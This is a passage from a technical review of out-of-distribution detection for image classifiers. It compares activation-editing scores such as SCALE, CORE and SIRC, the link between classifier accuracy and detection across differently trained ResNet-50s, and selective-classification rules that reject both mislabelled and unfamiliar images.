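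The largest accuracy loss is 0.21 points, on ImageNet-200, which is surprisingly small for an edit that discards every original activation value. Djurisic and colleagues had found that a ResNet-50 keeps about 95% of its accuracy when random values replace the strongest activations. With RAS, which also preserves the order of the activations, the same architecture keeps 99.8%. The order evidently contains almost all the information that determines the predicted label. Some individual predictions may still change, even on ViT-B/16, where the accuracy is identical to two decimals.

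### Absolute values and anti-coherence

Kim and colleagues fix SCALE's ratio by replacing each feature hⱼ with its absolute value |hⱼ| when computing the percentile, the total and the sum of the largest activations. All three vectors in the signed example then have a ratio of 6.0 / 4.0 = 1.5. The ratio stays the same on a network with non-negative features.

They then lower the ratio for images with conflicting evidence for the predicted class. A feature supports that class if its product with the class's weight is positive and opposes it if the product is negative. Let C_p be the sum of the positive products and C_n the total size of the negative ones. The anti-coherence A and the new ratio are

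A = C_n / (C_p + C_n)

r_anti = r_abs − λA

where r_abs is the ratio from absolute values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Take the last vector in the signed example and suppose the predicted class has weights (1, −2, 0.5, 1, −1, 1). The products are 0.2, 6.0, 0.3, −0.9, −0.3 and 1.0, so C_p is 7.5, C_n is 1.2 and A is about 0.14. With λ = 1, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.36 and the multiplier from 4.48 to 3.90. OOD images tended to have a higher A than ID images on every network that Kim and colleagues plotted.

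They tested ten ImageNet networks on OpenOOD's five OOD sets. The table gives the AUROC for seven of the networks, with Mahalanobis distance and KNN for comparison.

| Network | Energy | SCALE | SCALE with absolute values | Anti-coherence | Mahalanobis | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.71% | 90.24% | 90.24% | 90.65% | 66.58% | 81.69% |
| MobileNetV2 | 81.33% | 86.66% | 86.66% | 87.27% | 51.56% | 76.18% |
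| ViT-B/16 | 72.05% | 68.31% | 81.59% | 82.92% | 86.77% | 84.01% |
| Swin-B | 64.20% | 63.58% | 77.51% | 83.29% | 86.74% | 85.67% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 57.63% | 64.32% | 81.45% | 86.32% | 87.30% | 86.61% |
| DeiT3-B | 77.71% | 80.49% | 80.49% | 83.44% | 86.76% | 83.69% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 66.60% | 50.79% | 80.89% | 82.52% | 83.44% | 82.16% |

Taking absolute values accounts for most of the improvement on ViT-B/16 and EfficientNet-B1, while the anti-coherence penalty adds five to six points on Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B. Averaged over all ten networks, the full method has an AUROC of 85.81% and an FPR95 of 52.76%, compared with 71.28% and 70.39% for SCALE. On CIFAR-10, it raises AUROC from SCALE's 86.21% to 91.62%, but Kim and colleagues report that several simpler methods beat it on CIFAR-100.

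These FPR95 figures aren't comparable with those for RAS. Kim and colleagues count the OOD images accepted, whereas Guglielmo and Masana seem to use OpenOOD's reversed convention. For energy on a ResNet-50, the two papers give 64.91% and 50.46%, even though the AUROCs they report differ by only 0.32 points.

Kim and colleagues report no accuracy figures with these results. Their argument that the label stays the same assumes that every bias is zero, so their guarantee, like SCALE's, does not cover networks with nonzero biases.

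### CORE

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, leave the features alone and add a second score to energy. They split the features of each image into a part that lies along the weight vector w of the predicted class and a residual at right angles to it:

h∥ = (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

h⊥ = h − h∥

For each class, CORE averages the residuals of some training images and scales the result to length one to get a typical residual direction μ. The second score is the cosine of the angle between a test image's residual and μ for its predicted class. CORE then subtracts the ID average from each score, divides by the ID standard deviation and adds the two results.

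Suppose w = (1, 0, 0) and μ = (0, 0.8, 0.6). The feature vectors (4, 3, 0) and (4, 0, −3) both give this class a logit of 4, ignoring the bias. Their residuals, (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, −3), have cosines of 0.8 and −0.6 with μ, so the second image looks much less like a member of the class.

Yang and colleagues tested five networks, two trained on CIFAR-100 and three on ImageNet, with eight OOD sets for each. The table gives the average AUROC.

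| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 80.3% | 77.2% | 82.0% | 79.3% | 84.0% |
| ReAct | 80.4% | 75.9% | 86.2% | 81.8% | 86.7% |
| ASH | 80.8% | 77.4% | 83.7% | 36.8% | 53.4% |
| SCALE | 81.4% | 78.1% | 86.7% | 71.0% | 85.0% |
| Mahalanobis, features scaled to length one | 81.1% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 84.1% | 89.3% |
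| CORE | 82.1% | 80.8% | 86.7% | 84.3% | 90.7% |

CORE has the best average of the 17 methods compared, at 84.9%, and no bad result on any of the five networks, but its lead is small. It ties with SCALE on the ResNet-50 and beats the scaled Mahalanobis distance by only 0.2 points on ViT-B/16. On CIFAR-100, a combination of Mahalanobis distance and KNN did better than CORE, with 87.7% on the ResNet-18.

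The residual has no effect on the predicted class's logit, but it does affect the logits of the other classes, and therefore the energy score. Yang and colleagues' description of it as everything the classifier discards is therefore too broad. Although the two parts are at right angles, the scores are not statistically independent. Their correlations were 0.30 and 0.40 in the two cases Yang and colleagues plotted, low enough for each score to catch images that the other misses.

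CORE can't change the predicted class, because it reads the features and original logits without modifying them. For a ResNet-50, the typical directions take up only about 8 megabytes, and about 13 training images per class were enough to estimate them.

### Mahalanobis distance and KNN recover

Mahalanobis distance does poorly on ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, but it beats anti-coherence scaling on all seven networks with signed features that Kim and colleagues tested. KNN beats anti-coherence scaling on six of the seven. Neither Mahalanobis distance nor KNN can change a predicted label, so both leave classification accuracy exactly the same. Both need access to training images, which anti-coherence scaling doesn't.

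Relative Mahalanobis distance follows the same pattern. It takes the distance to the nearest class and subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images. Guglielmo and Masana report an average FPR95 of 62.5% on a ResNet-50, 48.7% on a Swin and 31.7% on ConvNeXt-B. How these networks are trained may matter as much as their architecture. Müller and Hein (2024) found in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection* that ordinary Mahalanobis distance worked very well on ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k but badly on ViTs pretrained on images with captions.

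Storing fewer training images to save memory may not work as well for KNN on transformers. On a ViT-B/16, Yang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 77.8% with all the training images stored but 44.8% with 1% of them. On Swin-B, storing 10% of the images gave a worse result than storing 1% (71.4% against 83.6%), so sample size can't be the whole explanation. An unsuitable k might be part of it. A user should test a reduced store before relying on it.

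### Edits can also fail on non-negative features

Non-negative features don't guarantee that an edit will help. On the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Guglielmo and Masana found that ReAct lowered the energy score's AUROC from 90.00% to 89.31%, and ASH-S lowered it to 82.90%. With the same architecture on CIFAR-100, both edits raised AUROC slightly, from 80.15% to 80.52% with ReAct and 81.52% with ASH-S.

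Sun and colleagues had found that ReAct improved softmax confidence, energy and ODIN (a version of softmax confidence that rescales the logits and slightly alters the image) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They also used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR, so the architecture alone can't explain the disagreement on CIFAR-10. But the two networks were trained separately, which might account for a drop as small as 0.69 points.

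The clipping level may also matter. When Zhao and colleagues applied ReAct with its usual 90th-percentile clipping to a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 76.46%, compared with 93.51% for the energy score alone.

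## Whether more accurate classifiers detect OOD images better

The choice of classifier can change how well a detector works. Retraining a network to gain a few points of accuracy may improve or worsen detection, although researchers long assumed that detection would improve.

### Early evidence that the two rise together

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that a classifier's ability to detect images from classes it has never seen was highly correlated with its accuracy on the known classes. The correlation held across several loss functions and architectures, both on small benchmarks and on ImageNet. They got the best results at the time on several benchmarks by improving the accuracy of an ordinary classifier and scoring images by the maximum logit. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) report in *One Model, Many Behaviors* that Galil and colleagues found a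 similar correlation for softmax confidence in a survey of pretrained networks.

More accurate classifiers should detect OOD images better because softmax confidence tends to be lower on mistakes. A classifier that makes fewer mistakes should therefore have fewer ID images with OOD-like scores.

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), two of whom worked on the original finding, reported an exception in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. They compared ordinary training with a special open-set loss and with outlier exposure. Training methods with higher accuracy detected OOD images better on small datasets but worse on large ones. The trend lines are based on only a handful of training methods, so they are weak evidence about classifiers in general.

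### Fifty-six versions of one network

The earlier surveys compared different architectures. A larger network is often more accurate, but its features also differ in other ways that could themselves help or hurt detection. Krumpl and colleagues therefore used only ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-1K and varied the training procedure.

Their 56 networks consist of the original baseline, 15 from a series on adversarial training (training on images altered to fool the network), 22 with various kinds of data augmentation, seven with contrastive or self-supervised training, ten with newer training recipes designed for high accuracy, and one with frozen random filters. They tested 21 detectors on each, including softmax confidence, energy, KNN, ViM, ReAct, ASH and SCALE. They also retuned the detectors' settings for each network, so a poor result for ReAct, for example, isn't simply due to using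 a percentile chosen for the baseline.

The eight OOD sets are OpenOOD's five for ImageNet, plus MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a collection of synthetic images such as noise. The total is 56 × 21 × 8 = 9,408 AUROCs.

### A rise, then a fall

Krumpl and colleagues summarise the results with Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each accuracy and each AUROC with its rank and measures how well the two orders agree. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if neither tends to rise with the other. With n items and no ties, it is

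ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Because it uses only the order, the relationship doesn't have to be a straight line.

Accuracy and AUROC can be strongly related even when their rank correlation is near zero. Suppose five networks, listed from least to most accurate, have AUROCs of 70%, 90%, 88%, 86% and 84%. AUROC rises sharply at first and then falls with every further gain in accuracy. The AUROC ranks are 1, 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the squared rank differences sum to 20 and Spearman's ρ is exactly 0.

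Across the 56 networks, AUROC tends to rise with accuracy up to the baseline's 76.19% (correlation 0.38) and fall very slightly above it (−0.082). Over the whole range, the correlation is 0.04. The same rise and fall appears for near-OOD, far-OOD, MNIST-like and synthetic images.

The decline is larger than −0.082 suggests. That figure seems to pool individual results, which differ mostly because some OOD sets are harder and some detectors are better. The pattern is clearer in each network's average AUROC, whose rank correlation with accuracy is about 0.7 among the 29 networks less accurate than the baseline and about −0.5 among the 26 more accurate ones.

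Even so, accuracy is a poor predictor of how well any particular network detects OOD images. The table shows some of the networks above the baseline, with AUROC averaged over all detectors and OOD sets. timm is a software library that offers several training recipes.

| Training | ID accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| timm A3 | 77.45% | 79.07% |
| AutoAugment | 77.52% | 89.54% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 84.13% |
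| AugMix | 77.63% | 89.72% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.65% |
| timm A1 | 80.14% | 84.65% |
| timm A1h | 80.15% | 75.69% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 74.33% |

The first four networks are within 0.2 points of each other in accuracy but differ by more than ten points in AUROC. TorchVision 2, the most accurate of the 56 networks, detects OOD images about as well as an adversarially trained network with 56.15% accuracy. Its training recipe appears to be the one used for PyTorch's newer ResNet-50 weights, so switching from the older weights to gain accuracy could make detection much worse.

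### The fall depends on the detector

SCALE and ReAct decline markedly above the baseline. GEN, an entropy-like score based on the softmax probabilities, and GRAM, which checks how channels vary together in layers throughout the network, hardly decline. KL matching, which compares the softmax output with a typical output for each class, doesn't decline. Up to the baseline, softmax confidence and GEN improve steeply, while KNN improves only modestly.

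Despite its large decline, SCALE had the best average rank, 5.15, when Krumpl and colleagues ranked the 21 detectors on each network. GRAM's average rank was 6.54, but its results varied less from one network to another, and its average AUROC was only 1.74 points below its result on the baseline. Like ASH and ReAct, SCALE did best or nearly best on the baseline, the kind of network its designers used to develop it.

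An analysis of variance shows how much of the variation in AUROC goes with each factor:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Category of OOD images | 34.22% |
| Particular pairing of network and detector | 21.05% |
| Network | 9.69% |
| Detector | 7.08% |
| Other interactions | 17.35% |
| Unexplained | 10.62% |

The second row is the interaction between network and detector, which measures how much better or worse a detector does on a given network than the average quality of each would predict. Some of this share must be chance, because 56 networks and 21 detectors give many pairings to fit, but the reported test statistic implies that chance would produce only about 2.5 percentage points. Without the near-OOD sets, where every detector performs poorly, the share rises to about a third.

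How detectors rank on one ResNet-50 is a poor guide to how they rank on a ResNet-50 trained differently. For heavily regularised networks, Krumpl and colleagues recommend either using detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN, GRAM and relative Mahalanobis distance, or testing detectors on the network in question. In a smaller check on four vision transformers, KNN again held up better than the activation-editing methods.

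### What the newer recipes do to the features

MixUp blends two training images and trains the network to predict a matching blend of their labels. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and also mixes their labels. TorchVision 2 uses both, along with stronger augmentation, averaged weights and label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. MixUp, CutMix and label smoothing all discourage the network from scoring one class far above the others.

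Krumpl and colleagues compared the penultimate-layer features of these three networks with the baseline's. MixUp reduced the features' length, variance and effective dimensionality, and CutMix reduced them slightly more. With TorchVision 2, feature length and variance collapsed, and the share of activations near zero rose more than a hundredfold.

The largest logits of ID and OOD images then overlap more, and the difference in activations that ReAct relies on shrinks. The next table shows the effect on FPR95 with iNaturalist as the OOD set. Krumpl and colleagues used OpenOOD's software, so the figures presumably follow its reversed convention.

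| Training | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30.62% | 16.75% |
| MixUp | 57.70% | 40.46% |
| CutMix | 70.93% | 58.51% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.52% | 88.55% |

ReAct beats the maximum logit on the first three networks but does worse on TorchVision 2, where clipping seems to remove more useful information than noise.

The networks' confidence fits this explanation. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 3.62 points for the baseline and 41.27 for TorchVision 2. Because TorchVision 2 is right 80.92% of the time, it can be overconfident by at most about 19 points on average, so it must be far less confident than its accuracy warrants. The timm recipes A1 and A1h have almost equal accuracy, but A1 has a calibration error of 8.71 points, while A1h, which detects OOD images much worse, has 43.78.

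Underconfidence can't fully explain poor detection, because timm A3 detects poorly with a calibration error of only 6.60 points. Across all the networks, calibration error has a rank correlation of −0.17 with AUROC, and most of that correlation comes from the adversarially trained networks.

### Are detectors only finding mistakes?

If detectors mainly separated correctly classified images from everything else, higher accuracy would automatically improve their results. AUROC makes this easy to check, because it is an average over pairs of ID and OOD images. For a classifier with accuracy a,

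AUROC = a · AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) · AUROC(wrong)

where the two terms on the right compare OOD images with correctly classified and misclassified ID images. Krumpl and colleagues report these figures for three detectors:

| Detector | Correct ID against OOD | Misclassified ID against OOD | Correct against misclassified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.72% | 67.70% | 84.75% |
| KNN | 89.13% | 83.96% | 63.15% |
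| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% | 50.03% |

Softmax confidence fails to separate many misclassified ID images from OOD images. GRAM is no better than chance at separating correctly classified ID images from misclassified ones, but it separates both groups from OOD images equally well, so it can't be relying on the classifier's mistakes. On the baseline network, all 21 detectors beat chance even at separating misclassified ID images from OOD images.

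The formula also shows that having fewer mistakes explains little of the rise. The gap between the first two columns averages about ten points over all detectors, so raising accuracy from 56% to 76% with both columns fixed would add only about two points of AUROC. In the adversarial series, reducing one kind of adversarial training from its strongest setting to zero raised accuracy from 56.15% to 75.90% and average AUROC from 74.45% to 88.90%, a gain of more than 14 points. Most of the AUROC gain must therefore come from changes in the features or logits.

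### Pretraining data can matter more than accuracy

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested softmax confidence as an OOD detector on 54 networks, covering nine types of architecture and six pretraining set-ups. For networks with low or moderate ImageNet accuracy, AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, AUROC varied much more on ImageNet-OOD, a test set of unfamiliar classes, and the pretraining data became important.

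These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Krumpl and colleagues. Li and colleagues used only one score in this comparison, and detection with that score also improves steeply with accuracy in the 56-network study. Many of Li and colleagues' most accurate networks also had extra training data, which none of the 56 ResNet-50s had.

Some of that extra data resembles the OOD test images. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21K, and several of the best networks had trained on ImageNet-21K before learning the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their AUROC was much higher than that of other networks with nearly the same accuracy. They had probably already trained on labeled images of the OOD classes. SSB-hard also comes from ImageNet-21K, so it could inflate the AUROC of such networks in the same way.

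Müller and Hein found similarly mixed results across 296 vision transformers. Among those trained only on ImageNet-1K, the maximum logit's detection performance on NINCO had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy. Stronger augmentation improved both accuracy and detection, so detection doesn't necessarily decline at high accuracy. Among transformers pretrained on captioned images, accuracy predicted detection poorly, and ViM did no better than scores based on the logits.

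Mahalanobis distance was least consistent on synthetic images, which should be easy to detect. Some networks with over 84% accuracy accepted between 20% and 80% of these images, while others with about 79% accuracy accepted almost none. When networks started from the same ImageNet-21K checkpoints, final training on ImageNet-1K with a learning rate of 0.01 usually gave an FPR95 near 0%, while a rate of 0.03 always gave at least 30%.

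### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that choosing a different network doesn't fix the underlying problem, which is that the scores don't directly measure whether an image comes from outside the training distribution. A logit-based score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known class to pick, and a feature-based score measures whether the image's features are unusual. Because a classifier is trained only to distinguish its own classes, it may not learn the features that would set an unfamiliar image apart, so the image can look ordinary on both scores.

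Their clearest example is a ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. It was 95% accurate, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from ID images with an AUROC of only 53.7%. The model didn't need to learn how cats differ from dogs in order to tell cats from trucks.

Detectors also mistake some in-distribution images for OOD ones. ImageNet photos that show objects from several ImageNet classes are in-distribution, but the right label is ambiguous, so the classifier's confidence is low. Logit-based scores separated these photos from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

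To estimate how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features. Even with features from ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large transformer, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points short of perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible for any feature-based method, which goes too far because a linear classifier can miss differences that a curved boundary or a nearest-neighbour search would find. The experiment also used only penultimate features, and earlier layers may keep information that the penultimate layer discards.

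In a second experiment, restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful feature directions for a given OOD set raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so a user who doesn't know what kind of OOD image to expect can't choose the right directions in advance. The same problem applies to ViM, which finds its subspace from ID images alone. In these tests, ViM didn't consistently beat softmax confidence or Mahalanobis distance.

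Logit-based scores performed at about chance on the "striped" images in Textures, which Li and colleagues attribute to overconfidence on OOD images. This is a weaker example because many of those images show zebras, an ImageNet class, so high confidence is often correct.

The best available reply comes from the test on misclassified images, although Krumpl and colleagues didn't design it for that purpose. Detectors that measured only uncertainty about the label should fail when the classifier gets the ID images wrong. But KNN loses only about five points on this test, and GRAM loses none. GRAM also uses earlier layers, so a lack of information in the penultimate features needn't limit it.

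This answers only part of the objection, because it shows that some scores measure more than label uncertainty but not that they can detect an OOD image whose features match a known class throughout the network. The three-class example is also unusually difficult. A network that has to separate 1,000 classes must learn many more distinctions, and some of them will help it detect unfamiliar objects. Li and colleagues themselves accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps. A score that doesn't directly measure whether an image is OOD can still be useful if it usually separates OOD images from in-distribution ones, as it does on most far-OOD benchmarks. The objection is strongest for near-OOD images and for classifiers with few classes.

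### Accuracy may not be the cause

Krumpl and colleagues warn that correlations within groups of networks don't imply causation. In their data, all nine networks with more than 79% accuracy come from the group of newer recipes, and most of the least accurate ones had adversarial training. The rise and fall could therefore be due to how these kinds of training change the features rather than to accuracy itself, and a different selection of recipes could give a different curve.

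The correlations' small p-values don't help with this, because the 9,408 results come from only 56 networks, and results from the same network aren't independent. The study also has just one network per recipe, so it can't show how much AUROC would change if someone repeated training from a new random start.

Changing one part of training while keeping the rest fixed gives better evidence. Wang, Vaze and Han did this by adding MixUp to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, averaging over five runs. Accuracy rose from 95.45% to 95.81%, while the energy score's average AUROC over six OOD sets fell from 94.53% to 83.48%. On open-set tests, where the unfamiliar images come from unseen classes in the same or similar datasets, the energy score's AUROC barely changed, from 90.34% to 90.59%. So MixUp can make detection worse, but how much depends on the kind of OOD image.

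In OpenOOD, by contrast, AugMix raised both the accuracy of a ResNet-50 and the AUROC of ASH. Augmentation methods that improve accuracy can thus either improve or worsen detection, which is hard to explain if accuracy itself drives detection. A user who replaces a classifier with a more accurate one needs to retune and retest the detector on the new network.

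## Evaluations that count wrong labels and missed OOD images together

Under AUROC and FPR95, accepting an ID image counts as correct even when the classifier mislabels it. But a user would want the system to withhold a wrong label whether the image is ID, such as a goldfish labelled "tench", or OOD, such as a page of text labelled "goldfish". In selective classification, a system should answer when its label is right and abstain otherwise. The classic version uses only ID images. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, studied the version that also includes OOD images, where the system should abstain on those images and on its own mistakes.

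### Coverage, selective risk and the area under the curve

Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, and any answer to an OOD image counts as wrong. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually selective risk too. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The area under it (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

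Suppose a system receives four ID images, of which it labels three correctly and one wrongly, and two OOD images. Detectors A and B rank the six images differently. With each column below, the threshold moves down one image in the ranking.

| Number of answers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image that A adds | correct | wrong | correct | correct | OOD | OOD |
| Selective risk with A | 0% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 40% | 50% |
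| Image that B adds | correct | correct | correct | OOD | wrong | OOD |
| Selective risk with B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 40% | 50% |

Averaging the six risks gives an AURC of about 33% for A and 19% for B, so B is the better choice for someone who wants correct answers. A is still the better OOD detector. Its AUROC is 100%, because it ranks all four ID images above both OOD images, while B's is 87.5%.

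The risk also depends on how much each mistake costs. Xia and Bouganis give a wrong label on an ID image a cost of β and an accepted OOD image a cost of 1 − β. If the system accepts C correctly labelled ID images, W wrongly labelled ones and O OOD images, then

risk = (βW + (1 − β)O) / (C + W + O)

More OOD images among the inputs make O larger, so the same detector's risk changes with the mix of ID and OOD images. Papers also define coverage differently. Some count all inputs, some count only ID images, and Xia and Bouganis use the share of correctly labelled ID images that the system accepts. Areas from different papers are therefore not comparable.

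### How better OOD detection can worsen the joint result

A detector can achieve a higher AUROC than softmax confidence in two ways. It can give OOD images lower scores, which also helps selective classification, or it can give misclassified ID images higher scores, which makes the system accept more of those images.

Xia and Bouganis expected scores that move away from the softmax to be worse at separating correct from incorrect ID predictions. Training fits the softmax output to the probability of each label given the image, so the top probability should be low when the classifier is likely to be wrong. Energy and ViM's residual lose some or all of that information. In their tests, softmax confidence separated correct from incorrect ID predictions with an AUROC of 90.41%, compared with 82.05% for energy and 80.62% for ViM. The residual alone was slightly worse than chance, at 47.59%.

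These figures come from a ResNet-50 trained five times on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with an error rate of 19.01%. The threshold accepts 95% of the correctly labelled ID images, and the figures show how many misclassified and OOD images also get through. The OOD figures are averages over nine datasets. If both kinds of mistake count equally, a score produces fewer wrong answers than softmax confidence when the share of OOD images among the inputs is above the value in the last column.

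| Score | Misclassified ID images accepted | OOD images accepted | Better than softmax confidence above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.13% | 43.25% | |
| Energy | 69.79% | 35.32% | 30% OOD |
| ViM | 78.13% | 38.14% | 49% OOD |
| SIRC (entropy and residual) | 54.01% | 30.05% | 3% OOD |

The break-even share for energy follows from the other columns. Energy accepts 17.66 percentage points more of the misclassified images. Misclassified images make up 19.01% of the ID images, so this adds about 3.4 wrong answers per 100 ID images. Energy also accepts 7.93 fewer of every 100 OOD images. The two effects balance when OOD images make up about 30% of the inputs.

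So energy can do better than softmax confidence on the joint task, but only when OOD images are common and of the right kind. On textures, random noise and two sets of medical images, energy accepted an average of 17.7% of the OOD images, compared with 37.6% for softmax confidence. On the four sets that Xia and Bouganis call "close", which include iNaturalist and classes similar to the ID ones, energy accepted slightly more than softmax confidence, 46.3% compared with 44.8%. On those sets, energy does worse on the joint task however common OOD images are.

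Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, found an even sharper reversal on the four-set ImageNet test when they compared softmax confidence with GradNorm, a score based on the size of the network's gradients. For the same network and OOD images, the FPR95 of softmax confidence was 27.54 points higher than GradNorm's when all validation images counted as ID, but 16.55 points lower when only correctly classified images counted.

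### SIRC: using the features only when they look unusual

Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC) is Xia and Bouganis's attempt to detect more OOD images without accepting more mistakes. It combines a softmax-based score S₁, such as confidence or negative entropy, with a feature-based score S₂, such as the negative of ViM's residual:

SIRC = −(S₁max − S₁) · (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

S₁max is the highest value S₁ can take, which is 1 for confidence. The constants come from ID data alone, with a equal to the mean of S₂ minus three times its standard deviation, and b equal to one divided by that standard deviation.

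If an image has a confidence of 0.9 and its S₂ is average for ID images, the second factor is 1 + e⁻³ ≈ 1.05 and the score is −0.105, close to the −0.1 it would have without the feature score. If its S₂ is instead five standard deviations below average, the factor is 1 + e² ≈ 8.39 and the score is −0.839. An image with average S₂ would need a confidence of about 0.2 to score that low. The feature score therefore has little effect on the scores of most ID images, and SIRC ranks their correct and incorrect predictions almost as softmax confidence does.

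ViM instead adds its residual term to the energy score at full strength for every image, which makes detection worse when the residual is misleading. The residual did worse than chance on frames from colonoscopy videos, and ViM accepted 44.55% of them, compared with 14.19% for energy alone. SIRC with entropy and the residual accepted 18.10%, close to the 17.55% for entropy alone.

### The best possible rejection rule

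SIRC's formula was designed by intuition. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) asked in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* what the ideal rule would be if the distributions of ID and OOD images were known. Let π be the share of OOD images among the inputs, p_I(x) and p_O(x) the probability densities of image x among ID and OOD images, and r(x) the probability that the label is wrong if x is an ID image. The loss is 1 for mislabelling an ID image, ε₁ for rejecting an ID image, ε₂ for labelling an OOD image, and ε₃ for rejecting an OOD image.

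Answering is the better choice when its expected cost is lower than that of rejecting:

(1 − π) p_I(x) r(x) + π p_O(x) ε₂ < (1 − π) p_I(x) ε₁ + π p_O(x) ε₃

Dividing by (1 − π) p_I(x) and rearranging gives the rule:

r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) · π/(1 − π) · p_O(x)/p_I(x) < ε₁

The left side adds the risk of a wrong label to a multiple of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical the image is of OOD data than of ID data. The higher the risk of a wrong label, the lower the likelihood ratio must be for the system to answer. Suppose 10% of inputs are OOD, and the loss is 0.3 for rejecting an ID image, 1 for answering on an OOD image, and 0 for rejecting an OOD image. If the label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the system should answer when the likelihood ratio is below 1.8. If that chance is 28%, the limit falls to 0.18.

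Franc and colleagues also considered users who can't put a number on how bad each mistake is. One version of the problem minimises errors on accepted ID images while limiting the share of ID images rejected and the share of OOD images accepted. Another limits the share of accepted images that are OOD. In both, an optimal rule still compares a weighted sum of the same two quantities with a threshold, and only the weight and the threshold change.

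*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives essentially the same rule and shows why softmax confidence isn't enough in general. Two images can be equally ambiguous among the known classes even though one of them almost certainly shows an unknown class. The softmax covers only the known classes, so it gives both images the same top probability, and no confidence threshold can reject one and accept the other.

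The rule also shows a weakness in SIRC, which multiplies its two terms instead of adding them. If S₁ is at its maximum, the first factor is zero, so the image gets the highest possible score no matter how unusual its features are. The optimal rule would reject such an image if its likelihood ratio were high enough.

### The optimal form needs good scores

No real detector knows these probabilities, so both groups substitute existing scores. Franc and colleagues added softmax confidence to KNN or ViM. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, they compared error rates on the accepted ID images when the detector accepts 80% of all ID images:

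| Score | Error on accepted ID images | AUROC against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.676% | 87.1% |
| ReAct | 0.856% | 86.4% |
| KNN | 0.665% | 89.6% |
| ViM | 1.232% | 87.2% |
| KNN with softmax confidence | 0.652% | 89.6% |
| ViM with softmax confidence | 0.676% | 87.9% |

They conclude that the combinations consistently do better, but the margins are tiny. KNN with softmax confidence beats KNN alone by 0.013 points, about one image among the roughly 8,000 accepted. The limit on accepted OOD images was also lenient, because they set it to the highest share that any of the compared methods reached. In the table, pairing ViM with softmax confidence does remove ViM's large disadvantage on ID errors.

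Narasimhan and colleagues report larger gains. Their "plug-in" rule puts existing scores into the optimal formula and needs no OOD images for training. They tested it on a 101-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, using equal numbers of ID and OOD images and weighting an accepted OOD image three times as heavily as a wrong label. With celebrity photos as the OOD images and ViM's residual as the feature score, the area under the risk-coverage curve was 0.145, compared with 0.178 for SIRC and 0.241 for softmax confidence.

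Results on other datasets were less favourable. Against ImageNet-O, the same plug-in rule had an area of 0.378, worse than the 0.325 for softmax confidence. With the total size of the features in place of the residual, the plug-in rule did worse than softmax confidence on all eight OOD sets. The formula is optimal only for the true likelihood ratio, and a feature score can approximate that ratio poorly. When it does, SIRC's cautious use of the feature score can be an advantage, even though SIRC's form is theoretically wrong.

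### Two scores, two thresholds

A simpler design gives each score its own threshold. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept an image only if it passes the thresholds for both an OOD score, which measures how familiar the image is, and a second score, usually softmax confidence, which measures how reliable the label is. This differs slightly from the optimal rule, which adds the two doubts together and so might reject an image that barely passes both tests.

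They grade such systems with two measures, where DS stands for "double scoring". For DS-F1, precision is the share of accepted images that are ID and correctly labelled, and recall is the number of those images divided by the number of all ID images. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

DS-F1 is the highest F1 over all pairs of thresholds. Recall can't exceed the classifier's accuracy, so accuracy also limits DS-F1. A classifier that is 77.32% accurate can reach a DS-F1 of at most 87.2%, even with perfect rejection.

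DS-AURC is the double-score version of the area under the risk-coverage curve, where coverage counts only ID images. When several pairs of thresholds give the same coverage, DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk.

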